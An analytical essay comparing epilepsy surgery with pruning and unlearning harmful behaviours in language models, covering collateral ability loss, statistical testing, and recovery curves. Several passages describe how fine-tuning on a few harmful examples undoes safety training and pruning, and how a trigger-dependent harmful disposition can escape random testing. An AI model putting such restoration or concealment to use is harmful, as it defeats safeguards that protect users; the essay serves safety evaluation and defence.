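A surgeon removes a continuous piece of tissue, and the cut can sever fibres that connect other parts of the brain. In *White matter resection and verbal memory deficits after temporal lobe epilepsy surgery*, Binding, Giampiccolo and colleagues (2026) studied 146 patients who had surgery on the left temporal lobe. They used a map of typical fibre paths to estimate which bundles each surgeon had cut. One was the fornix, which links the hippocampus to the thalamus and other deep structures. The patients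 took a word-list test before and after surgery, and the researchers counted a decline only if it was clearly worse than expected from the patient's age, earlier score and amount of tissue removed.

Memory declined in about 25% of patients whose fornix had probably been cut during surgery, compared with 5% of those whose fornix was probably intact. Cutting it was not associated with better seizure control, so patients seem to have gained nothing from the extra memory loss. Cutting a second fibre bundle, the ventral cingulum, was also associated with worse memory, but 62.5% of those patients were completely seizure-free after a year, compared with 38.5% of the others. Two other analyses, based on fibre scans from fewer patients, did not confirm this benefit.

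Setting a weight to zero does not carry this risk. A program can change one number among billions and leave the rest alone, so being close to the target does not endanger a wanted function. A model loses wanted abilities when they use the same weights as the harmful behaviour, like the two replies that depended on unit *v* in the toy network. Surgeons face this problem as well as the risk to nearby tissue, since a hippocampus that starts seizures may also store memories.

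The premise that someone can remove the harm is therefore easier to satisfy in a model, even if the harmful weights are scattered. Whether the losses are bounded depends on how much the wanted and unwanted behaviour share. Researchers can estimate this by comparing gradients. Suppose a developer takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss on unwanted data fastest. Then:

rise in loss on unwanted data ≈ *η*|*g*<sub>u</sub>|²

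rise in loss on wanted data ≈ *η*|*g*<sub>u</sub>||*g*<sub>w</sub>| cos *θ*

Here *g*<sub>u</sub> and *g*<sub>w</sub> are the gradients for the unwanted and wanted data, and *η* is the step size. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the gradients are equally long and their cosine is 0.99, each unit of intended damage comes with 0.99 units of collateral damage.

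Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, measured this overlap in two image-recognition networks that they wanted to forget some of the pictures in two of ten categories. They compared each network at the point where training would normally stop and after grokking, a late jump in accuracy on new pictures that can follow a long period without progress. The cosines were 0.990 and 0.999 at the normal stopping point, and 0.521 and 0.426 after grokking.

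Forgetting usually became more selective too, but not with every method. One method adds noise to the weights that matter most for the unwanted pictures. Before grokking, it lowered the larger network's accuracy by 2.1 points on wanted pictures and only 2.7 points on unwanted ones. After grokking, the drops were 0.6 and 19.6 points. Forgetting became less selective with gradient ascent, which repeats the step described above. Accuracy fell by 4.0 points on wanted pictures and 10.8 on unwanted ones before grokking, and by 19.0 and 29.1 points after. The early results for gradient ascent varied greatly between runs, and the formula is accurate only for small steps. *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) instead derives how the interaction between wanted and unwanted data affects a model's outputs.

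The networks that had grokked had also trained five to six times as long, so overlap may not fully explain the difference. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) ran a better-controlled test in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six language models on the same Wikipedia articles and used selective gradient masking, the method that confines a subject to reserved weights, for between 0% and 100% of the training steps. The more they used it, the more the models' internal activity differed between biology articles and other articles. The researchers then tried to remove biology from each model with three standard unlearning methods.

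For the same amount of forgetting, two of the unlearning methods made the most entangled model lose about four times as much on other subjects as the best-separated models did. Under the third method, it lost about 1.3 times as much, a difference within the margin of error. The data and unlearning methods were the same throughout, so this is good evidence that sharing causes collateral loss, although the masking may have changed the models in other ways.

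Choosing carefully which weights to change may achieve little when wanted and unwanted data share most of their weights. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) made an image network forget one of ten categories by changing only half of its weights. Changing a random half worked just as well as changing the half with the largest gradients for the unwanted category. They also compared that half with the one selected in the same way for the wanted categories. Of the weights in at least one of these halves, 39.5% were in both, compared with 33% expected for two random halves. The figure was 39.7% for two halves selected for different unwanted categories, so the selection was hardly specific to the category.

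Orgad and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no overlap between the weights for harmful responses and those for trivia. This may be partly because they selected about one weight in 100,000. A set containing half of all weights can hardly be specific to one kind of response.

### Diseased tissue and working weights

Surgeons often remove tissue that has already lost much of its normal function, and patients tend to lose more when the tissue still has most of its function. In *Long‐term memory trajectories in seizure‐free patients following epilepsy surgery for hippocampal sclerosis*, 16 patients could recall stories normally before left-sided surgery, and 13 of them (81%) had become worse at it ten or more years later. Only 4 of the 18 patients with poor recall before surgery (22%) had become worse.

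The study's definition of "worse" exaggerates this gap. Patients who started with normal scores counted as worse if they fell below the normal range, while those already below it had to fall by a standard deviation. By the stricter test of reliable change, only two of the 34 patients had declined. The difference between the groups is therefore weaker evidence than it appears from the percentages, although it is consistent with other studies of functional adequacy.

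Diseased tissue can be active too. *Reorganization of Verbal and Nonverbal Memory in Temporal Lobe Epilepsy* reports that patients with a scarred hippocampus remembered better if their inner temporal lobe was more active on the diseased side during memory tasks, and worse if it was more active on the healthy side. At least in these patients, the healthy side had not taken over effectively before surgery.

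Disease can weaken the useful functions of epileptic tissue, but a harmful subnetwork has no such disease. The model refused more often after pruning, and Orgad and colleagues infer that some of the deleted weights had normally suppressed refusals, which is useful in a model that should answer most questions. The harmful responses also depended on the rest of the network. When the researchers kept only the identified weights and set all the others to zero, the model collapsed.

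A model resembles a patient with normal memory more than one with a badly scarred hippocampus, because nothing has caused its wanted functions to move elsewhere before the removal. This makes it harder to satisfy the premises that losses are bounded and that the remaining system compensates.

A developer can partly make up for this with training that separates the behaviours before the removal, much as a child's brain often reorganizes before a hemispherectomy. Alignment training may separate them as a side effect, and the Wikipedia models show that developers can do it on purpose. But such training takes computation, and the developer has to plan it before knowing how well the removal will work.

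### When removal improves other abilities

Removing the source of seizures sometimes improves abilities that depend on other tissue. *Picture naming* (2026) cites studies in which naming declined in about 34% of patients after temporal lobe surgery and improved in up to 23.5%. In one of them, naming declined in patients whose surgery removed the sites where electrical stimulation had interrupted naming, and improved in patients who kept those sites. This improvement would be expected if the removed tissue had been interfering with the remaining sites.

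A model can also improve at a task after losing a part. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, searched three models with about 3 billion weights each for attention heads whose removal would help. They first switched off every head separately and tested the model on a set of practice questions. Then they took the ten most promising heads, tried every combination of up to three, and kept the best one. Finally, they tested that combination on new questions. Accuracy rose in all 12 cases, by the following number of percentage points:

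| Task | SmolLM3 | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 13.1 | 1.4 | 6.3 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Choosing how a passage continues | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Writing short programs | 1.6 | 1.8 | 5.2 |

SmolLM3 had the largest gain, from 70.4% to 83.5% on arithmetic. Some of the other gains are small enough to be due to chance. The programming test has 500 problems, for example, so a gain of 1.6 points means eight more correct answers. Still, all 12 results on new questions were gains, which would be surprising if the method did nothing.

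These gains look like the release that surgery sometimes brings, but the explanation that Nguyen and colleagues propose is different. They analyse a very simple model with three attention heads that learns two tasks. Both tasks supply a number *U*. The correct answer to task A does not depend on *U*, but the correct answer to task B does. The model has to use the same multiplier, *w*, for *U* in both tasks. If task B requires a multiplier of 2, the errors due to *U* are:

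error on task A = *w*²

error on task B = (*w* − 2)²

Training on both tasks equally leads to the compromise *w* = 1, with an error of 1 on each task. Suppose one head contains this multiplier and nothing else important. Removing the head sets *w* to 0, which lowers the error on task A to 0 but raises the error on task B to 4, so the total error doubles from 2 to 4.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training concentrates each feature in one of the three heads at random. Each of the two tasks also has its own useful feature. The head with the multiplier for *U* has a 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 probability of containing neither useful feature. Otherwise, removing that head would also remove at least one of them.

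In this theory, one task improves and another gets worse because the model no longer compromises between them. A seizure performs no task, so stopping it need not make anything else worse. The researchers caution that their theory may not explain the gains in real language models. They also report those gains on the tasks they used to choose the heads, so the gains don't show that the models improved overall.

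If task B is the harmful behaviour, however, a developer would want this trade, because removing the head would weaken the harm and improve a wanted ability. This could happen only where the two conflicted. Orgad and colleagues' pruned models show no sign of a general benefit, since most of their scores fell slightly.

This difference makes it harder to justify the losses from removing part of a model. Some patients benefit from surgery in ways other than having fewer seizures. Giampiccolo and colleagues cite a study in which cutting the fibres between the hemispheres could improve movement whether or not the seizures stopped. A developer has no comparable reason to expect a gain that offsets the losses.

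### Learning after the removal

A patient's brain continues to learn after surgery without anyone arranging it. Binding and colleagues tested patients' recall of a word list over five attempts. Three months after surgery, the patients recalled an average of 7.8 fewer words across the five attempts than they had before surgery. After a year, the difference had shrunk to 5.2 words.

The changes may continue for much longer. *Long-term memory plasticity in a decade-long connectivity study* (Fleury, Binding and colleagues, 2025) followed 25 patients for about ten years after temporal lobe surgery. Of the 12 who had surgery on the left, six improved in verbal memory between the first year and the last test, two stayed the same and four declined. Most of the healthy comparison group declined over a similar period. Brain scans taken while the patients memorized words showed that what remained of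 the left inner temporal lobe had become more closely linked with areas further back on both sides of the brain.

*Long‐term memory trajectories* is less hopeful. Six of the 18 patients with poor story recall before left-sided surgery improved within four years, but all six later fell back to their original level. The results may differ because every patient in that study had a scarred hippocampus, and Fleury and colleagues also found worse memory after ten years in patients with such scarring. They counted a gain of 0.31 standard deviations as an improvement, a low threshold, and 12 patients are too few to settle the matter. In both studies, memory changed long after surgery.

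A deployed model with fixed weights does not change in this way. Self-repair can reduce the effect of losing a component, but it happens immediately and does not grow with use. A model that wrongly refuses questions about personal finance after pruning will still refuse them a year later, unless someone retrains it.

This affects the two halves of the last premise differently. Compensation for wanted functions is harder to obtain, because the developer has to train the model further. Keeping the harm away is easier as long as the weights stay fixed, because the model can't develop a new source of it. A developer who retrains the model can choose examples of the wanted abilities, while a surgeon can't decide what a patient's brain will learn. But this choice gives only limited protection. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, training on ordinary instructions restored much of the hazardous knowledge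 that unlearning had blocked.

### Copies and repeated attempts

A surgeon operates on the only brain the patient has. A developer can copy a model, remove a different part from each copy, compare the results and return to the original if none is good enough. For each task, Nguyen and colleagues ran 576 ablations of single attention heads in SmolLM3 and another 165 of pairs and triples. An epilepsy team would have to choose one of these 741 operations using indirect evidence.

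Copies also allow controls that would be unethical in patients. Habbati and colleagues changed randomly chosen weights in another copy of the same network, which let them show that their choice of weights made no difference. A surgeon cannot remove a random piece of someone's brain to find out whether the chosen piece mattered. This is one reason epilepsy specialists still disagree about whether seizures have a local source, while an experiment can clearly answer a similar question about a network.

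The premises about finding and removing the harm are therefore much easier to satisfy in a model. So is the premise about losses, because the developer can measure the losses before accepting them. This advantage depends on good tests, because someone who tries hundreds of removals and keeps the best may pick one that happens to suit the test questions. Nguyen and colleagues guarded against this by using new questions for the final test. Orgad and colleagues got weaker results on new requests, which shows why this precaution matters.

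Restoring the original weights also fixes only the copies the developer controls. If a company publishes a pruned model's weights and then discovers a harmful side effect of the pruning, it can release a better version, but it can't recall the copies other people have downloaded.

### Harm that does not show itself

Most patients who come to surgery have had many seizures, and the team can film some of them. If seizures occurred independently and on average once a month, the lowest rate allowed in the Wiebe trial, a patient who had not improved would have an *e*<sup>−12</sup> chance, or about 1 in 160,000, of going a year without one. Real seizures tend to cluster and patients overlook some, but a year without seizures is still strong evidence that something has changed.

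A harmful disposition in a model may show up much less often than a patient's seizures. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, it will pass a test of 1,000 random prompts about 90% of the time. If it misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, random prompts may never reveal it. A developer can run far more tests than there are days in a patient's life, but has to know roughly which prompts to try.

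This makes the harm harder to find. Orgad and colleagues' method starts from examples of harmful responses, so it could not be used if nobody knew how to elicit them. An epilepsy team has a similar problem when a patient has no seizures during the hospital stay, but the team at least knows that it is waiting for a seizure.

It is also harder to tell whether the removal worked in a neural network. After Habbati and colleagues made their network forget a category, it never gave that category as an answer. But when they averaged the network's internal activity for five pictures from the category and checked whether other pictures produced activity close to this average, they could still recognize about 93% of them. The figure was 41.5% for a network trained without the category and 25.5% for an untrained one, so most of what their network had learned about the category remained.

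On a collection with 100 finer categories, the test could not distinguish the altered networks from the retrained one. Also, even if someone can recognize a category in a network's internal activity, the network may not produce a corresponding behaviour. Still, like the bilingual model that seemed to have lost its Korean, the network passed a test of its outputs while keeping much of what it had learned.

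### Deliberate restoration

Nobody tries to bring back a patient's seizures after surgery. Relapses happen naturally, so doctors can estimate the risk from how often earlier patients relapsed.

People may deliberately try to restore a harmful behaviour in a model. Orgad and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples can undo the safety training of current models, and such fine-tuning also undid much of their own pruning. An attacker can also copy the model and try many methods, only one of which has to succeed. The average result of ordinary use is a poor measure of this risk, so the developer has to consider the best attack that someone has the resources to carry out.

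This makes the premise that the harm stays away much harder to satisfy when other people can train the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can train it, and some companies let customers fine-tune models whose weights they never release. If a developer keeps the weights secure and offers no fine-tuning, outsiders can send prompts but cannot retrain the model. The same removal might therefore be adequate for a model that stays on a company's servers but not for one that anyone can download.

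### Direction of the seven differences

| Difference | Premise it affects | Removal in a model compared with surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons cut through neighbouring tissue; developers can zero single weights anywhere | Removal and bounded losses | Easier, unless wanted and unwanted behaviour share weights |
| Diseased tissue has often lost its function; harmful weights still do useful work | Bounded losses and compensation | Harder |
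| Stopping seizures can release other abilities; a model need not gain | Losses worth bearing | Harder to justify |
| A brain keeps learning; fixed weights do not change | Compensation without return of the harm | Harder to recover wanted abilities, easier to keep the harm away |
| Developers can copy and restore a model | Finding, removal and bounded losses | Easier |
| Seizures show themselves; a harmful disposition may stay hidden | Finding the source, and checking that the harm is gone | Harder |
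| Someone may retrain the model to restore the harm | No return of the harm | Harder if outsiders can train the model |

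## Which surgical practices could be used to test a model after removal?

Before operating, epilepsy teams try to predict what a patient will lose, and afterwards they measure the loss. Most of their methods have a counterpart for models, and several are easier to carry out on a model than on a patient. Researchers who adopt these methods could also easily copy some weaknesses of surgical research by accident.

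### The Wada test

The Wada test briefly anaesthetises one hemisphere so that doctors can see what the other can do alone. *Roles of fMRI and Wada tests in the presurgical evaluation of language* (Massot-Tarrús and Mirsattari, 2022) describes the procedure. Doctors first check the patient's arteries to see whether the drug could cross to the other hemisphere or reach areas that control breathing. They then inject the drug into the carotid artery on one side. Once the opposite arm is paralysed and the EEG slows, the patient follows commands, names objects, reads sentences and repeats phrases. Doctors must wait at least 30 minutes before testing the other side.

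Doctors compare the two hemispheres by subtracting one score from the other. If a patient answers 90% of the questions correctly with the right hemisphere anaesthetised and 20% with the left anaesthetised, the index is 90 − 20 = +70. Doctors commonly take an index of +50 or more to mean that language depends on the left hemisphere, −50 or less to mean the right, and anything in between to mean both.

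The evidence that the Wada test predicts losses is mixed. In *Wada test results contribute to the prediction of change in verbal learning*, Conradi, Rosenberg and colleagues (2021) studied 56 patients who had temporal lobe surgery. During the test, patients saw 16 pictures and words, which they had to recognize 15 to 30 minutes later. Wada results and memory scores from before surgery together explained 51% of the variation in how much verbal memory changed. But the researchers considered 11 possible predictors in only 56 patients, so their model might be less accurate for new patients. They also cite earlier studies in which the Wada test did not improve predictions.

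The Wada test is least reliable when it indicates that language depends on both hemispheres. In one study that Massot-Tarrús and Mirsattari cite, naming declined in 50% of such patients after left-sided surgery and in 10% after right-sided surgery, even though they might be expected to lose less from surgery on the left. The injection also causes a stroke in about 1% of patients. Most centres now use functional MRI instead. Barba, De Benedictis and colleagues write in *Beyond Broca and Wernicke* (2026) that doctors may still use the Wada test if the scan is inconclusive or conflicts with other findings.

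A developer can test a removal much more exactly than a surgeon can. The Wada drug affects far more of the brain than a temporal lobe resection removes, but setting the chosen weights to zero in a copy of a model gives the same outputs as removing them permanently. The developer can also ask the altered copy as many questions as necessary, while a surgeon's test has to end when the drug wears off. Researchers already switch off neurons and attention heads in this way, though usually to study the network rather than to test a permanent edit in advance. Fu and colleagues' method is also reversible, because leaving out their trained correction restores the original model.

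Neither kind of trial shows what happens to a patient in later years or to a model after further training.

### Mapping one site at a time

Electrical stimulation tests much smaller areas than the Wada test. Doctors pass a current between two neighbouring electrodes, typically at 50 pulses a second, while the patient names pictures or performs another task. They start at about 1 milliamp and raise the current in steps. In *Picture naming*, doctors stimulated 1,937 sites in 66 patients and disrupted naming at 376 sites (19%). Surgeons generally try to stay at least 1 cm away from such sites.

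The result of language mapping depends on the task the patient performs during stimulation. *Electrical Cortical Stimulation for Language Mapping in Epilepsy Surgery* (Zhu, Korona and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies with 1,196 patients. Counting aloud is quick and easy, but stimulation interrupted it in only 21% of the posterior regions. A surgeon who relied on counting could therefore remove tissue that the patient needs for naming.

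The map can also be wrong in either direction. Stimulation on the underside of the temporal lobe often disrupts naming, yet patients who lose this area usually recover at least partially within months. Other patients lose language even though the surgeon avoided every site the map marked as important. Some errors may occur because the current travels along nerve fibres and disrupts distant areas, as *Spatial-Temporal Functional Mapping Combined With Cortico-Cortical Evoked Potentials in Predicting Cortical Stimulation* points out. Few studies have compared the maps with patients' language after surgery, according to *Language Mapping Using Stereo Electroencephalography*.

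The equivalent in a model is to ablate one component at a time and test each ability, which gives a map of the components each ability depends on. A developer should use this map only to plan a removal, then test the whole removal on a copy of the model and record how far the losses differ from those forecast from the map. A developer could make this comparison for every removal, which surgeons rarely have enough data to do.

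Some of the brain areas that functional MRI shows as active during a task are not needed for it. In a study of 13 patients that Massot-Tarrús and Mirsattari cite, stimulation confirmed only 51% of the language areas that the scan had found around the temporal and parietal lobes. A probe that predicts a model's behaviour from a component's activity can likewise pick out a component that the behaviour doesn't need, so it matters to switch components off and not just observe them.

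### How many questions does a test need?

Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions about one ability correctly before a removal and 76% afterwards. The four-point drop may be a real loss or just chance. If each version answers its own set of *n* questions, the standard error, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance alone, is:

standard error = √(0.80 × 0.20/*n* + 0.76 × 0.24/*n*)

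With 500 questions for each version, the standard error is 2.6 points, so the four-point drop is about 1.5 standard errors. Researchers usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they treat it as real. If the true loss is four points, a developer who uses 500 questions will miss it about two times in three. With 5,000 questions, the standard error is 0.83 points and the drop is about 4.8 standard errors.

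Asking both versions the same questions gives a sharper test. Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, then drop out of the comparison. If *b* is the number of questions that only the original answers correctly and *c* the number that only the altered model answers correctly, then:

drop in standard errors ≈ (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*)

In every row of this table, the number of correct answers out of 500 falls from 400 to 380.

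| Correct only before (*b*) | Correct only after (*c*) | Drop in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 76 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 40 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 10 | 3.2 |

We would expect the first row if the two versions' answers were unrelated, and there the paired test has no advantage. The last row is more realistic because removing a few weights usually leaves most answers unchanged.

Surgical researchers already use this paired test, known as McNemar's test. In the study by Conradi and colleagues, 25 of the 56 patients had impaired verbal memory before surgery and 38 had it a year later. The test gave a *p*-value of 0.002. The same counts from two separate groups of 56 people would have given about 0.01.

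A larger test can detect smaller losses, including ones too small to matter. The developer should therefore decide before testing how large a loss would be unacceptable, and then use enough test questions to detect a loss of that size.

### One score for each ability

Psychologists test memory, naming and other abilities separately because surgery can affect them in opposite directions. After left temporal surgery, many patients get worse at naming, while their ability to list words that start with a given letter typically stays the same or improves. An average of the two scores could show no change.

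Suppose a developer tests a model on ten abilities, and it scores 80% on each. After a removal, nine scores stay at 80% and one falls to 60%. The average falls only to 78%, which might seem acceptable for removing a harmful behaviour, and it would not fall at all if the other nine scores each rose by just over two points. If the versions before and after the removal each answer a separate set of 500 questions per ability, the average's drop from 80% to 78% is about 2.5 standard errors, but the damaged ability's drop from 80% to 60% is about seven.

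Fu and colleagues tested for side effects with about 50 questions on each of 24 abilities, including mathematics, and reported the average score. After they removed mathematics from the model, this average rose from 49.7% to 51.6%, even though the model's accuracy in mathematics had fallen to 0% on a separate test. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the separate test compared the probabilities of two answers, while the questions behind the average required the model to write the right answer. Even so, a developer who looked only at the average would have seen no sign of this drop.

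With only 50 questions per ability, separate scores would not have been enough here. For a score near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two versions would be about 10 points, so even a 15-point loss could easily be due to chance.

Testing more abilities also produces more false alarms. If a developer runs ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. Lowering the chance to 0.5% per test brings the overall chance back to about 5%, but each test then needs more questions to detect the same loss.

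Separate scores also cannot reveal a loss that nobody thought to test for, such as the pruned Llama model's refusal to answer harmless questions about personal finance. Developers could look for such losses by testing the model on subjects close to the removed behaviour, much as surgeons concentrate on the functions of nearby tissue.

### Blinded graders and fair comparisons

People who expect an operation to work may judge its results too generously. In the Wiebe trial, the specialists who decided which events were seizures therefore did not know which patients had had surgery. A developer can do the same by mixing answers from the original and altered models and removing the labels before anyone grades them. This precaution is necessary when graders judge whether an answer is helpful or dangerous, but not for multiple-choice tests. An automated grader that receives only the question and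 the answer is already blinded, although a sudden increase in apologies might still reveal which answers came from the altered model.

Even when the grader is blinded, researchers can still choose favourable tests or settings. Fu and colleagues partly guarded against this by choosing their settings on one set of examples and measuring accuracy on another. A developer could go further by asking someone else to write the final questions and keep them secret until the removal is complete.

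A surgical trial needs similar patients who do not have the operation, but a developer can use the original model as an almost perfect control. If the developer also trains the model after the removal, the control should be a copy of the original given the same extra training, to separate the effects of the removal from those of the training. Another useful control, which some researchers already use, is a copy with randomly chosen weights removed.

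Just as surgery plus medication can be compared with medication alone, a model with the harmful part removed could be compared with the original, with the usual refusals and filters in place for both. Testing with refusals bypassed isolates the effect of the removal, but does not show how much harm the removal would prevent in a product that already has other safeguards.

### Relapse over years, recovery over training

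Surgeons present long-term results as a curve showing the share of patients who have not relapsed at each point after surgery. In *The long-term outcomes of epilepsy surgery*, Mohan, Keller and colleagues (2018) followed 284 patients in Liverpool for between 1 and 27 years. They estimated that 47% were still free of seizures involving loss of awareness after five years, and 38% after ten. The curve fell steeply at first and had almost levelled off by about six years, though some patients relapsed later.

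Researchers can use the Kaplan–Meier method to estimate such a curve even when they have followed some patients for much longer than others. Suppose 20 of 100 patients relapse in the first year, leaving 80 seizure-free. Thirty of those 80 then leave the study, and 5 of the remaining 50 relapse in the second year. The estimated share of patients still seizure-free after two years is 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%. The method assumes that the patients who left had the same prospects as those who stayed.

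For a model, the horizontal axis would show the amount of further training instead of years. Researchers already measure how many training steps a model needs to relearn a removed ability, and some compare that model with one that never had the ability. To draw a curve like the surgeons', a developer could fine-tune many copies on different data and plot the share whose harmful behaviour has not yet passed a set limit. If some copies were still below the limit when training stopped at 1,000 steps, the developer would know only that those copies had lasted at least 1,000 steps.

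Such a curve would help predict the effects of ordinary customers' fine-tuning. The developer should also report the fastest recovery, to account for deliberate attacks.

The limit also affects the result. In the Liverpool series, an estimated 70% of patients still had less than half as many seizures ten years after surgery as before it, but only 38% had gone those ten years without a seizure in which they lost awareness. A model could likewise remain much less harmful on average but still occasionally give a dangerous answer, so a developer may need one curve for average harm and another for the first serious failure.

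### Results by lesion and by behaviour

The overall result of surgery can be misleading for an individual patient, because the odds depend on the type of lesion. Mohan and colleagues grouped their patients by what the MRI showed before surgery.

| MRI finding | Patients | Seizure-free at 5 years | Seizure-free at 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampal sclerosis | 147 | 51% | 44% |
| Tumour | 33 | 60% | 44% |
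| Vascular abnormality | 23 | 36% | 0% |
| No visible lesion | 20 | 20% | 20% |

They again counted patients as seizure-free if their only seizures were ones without loss of awareness. Estimates for the smaller groups are rough. For patients without a visible lesion, the 95% confidence interval is 2% to 38%.

Reporting results separately for each group of patients also makes success rates easier to compare when the mix of patients changes. The Liverpool surgeons performed 41 operations for hippocampal sclerosis between 1997 and 1999, but only four between 2012 and 2014. If patients without hippocampal sclerosis do worse after surgery, this shift will lower the overall success rate even if the surgeons are as skilled as before.

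For models, the closest equivalent is to report results by type of behaviour. Fu and colleagues did this for the abilities they tried to remove. Accuracy fell by an average of 26 points, but individual results ranged from a fall of 100 points to a small rise. Results should also be reported separately for each model. When the researchers tried to remove common-sense reasoning from six models, accuracy fell by 10 points in Qwen3 and 38 in Ministral. A developer who knew only the average could not tell whether removal was likely to work for a particular behaviour in a particular model.

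### Weaknesses of the surgical evidence

Few randomized trials have tested epilepsy surgery, partly because patients are hard to recruit. A trial that compared radiosurgery with open surgery stopped early for this reason, according to Vakharia and colleagues. Without randomization, it is hard to tell which operation is better. In Liverpool, 49% of patients were seizure-free five years after a standard temporal lobe resection, compared with 31% after a more selective operation. But for years the surgeons used the selective operation mainly on the side dominant for language, so the two groups also differed in which side of the brain was diseased. A developer can avoid this problem by giving different treatments to identical copies of a model.

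Surgical patients are also carefully selected. Specialists had discussed all 897 patients in the Liverpool team's database, but only 291 had surgery. Conradi and colleagues excluded 13 of their original 69 patients because language barriers or intellectual disabilities had left their test results incomplete. Findings from the patients who remain may not apply to those left out. The same problem would arise if researchers published only the behaviours and models for which removal had worked. Fu and colleagues avoided it by listing all 24 abilities, including those their intervention barely affected.

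Studies of language after surgery are hard to compare because they use different tests and define decline differently. Puntambekar and colleagues cite a Finnish study in which up to 7% of patients became worse at naming and an Italian one in which 41% did. The Finnish researchers defined decline as a drop of more than one standard deviation, while the Italian ones used a reliable-change criterion and a different set of pictures. Nobody can tell from these figures how much of the gap reflects the surgery.

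Tests can also miss problems that matter to patients. Picture naming was the only measure of language in 62% of the 58 studies that Puntambekar and colleagues reviewed, but patients and carers also report problems with reading, writing and spelling. Similarly, a developer who used only a standard multiple-choice exam could miss losses that users would notice every day.

Stimulation mapping has no agreed criteria either. Zhu and colleagues found that the share of errors needed to call a site critical for language ranged from 25% to 100%. *A Data-Based Approach for Selecting Pre- and Intra-Operative Language Mapping Tasks* describes a protocol from tumour surgery in which doctors test each site at least three times and mark it if the patient fails at least 66% of the tests. A site where the patient failed two of three tests would count as a language site under that rule, but not at a centre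 that required errors in more than 75% of trials. Some centres count slurred speech as a language error, while others attribute it to the muscles of the tongue or throat and ignore it.

Researchers who remove behaviours from models could avoid this by agreeing on a common set of questions, a definition of a harmful answer and a limit for acceptable losses. They should also publish the models' individual answers, so others can apply a different limit without repeating the experiment.
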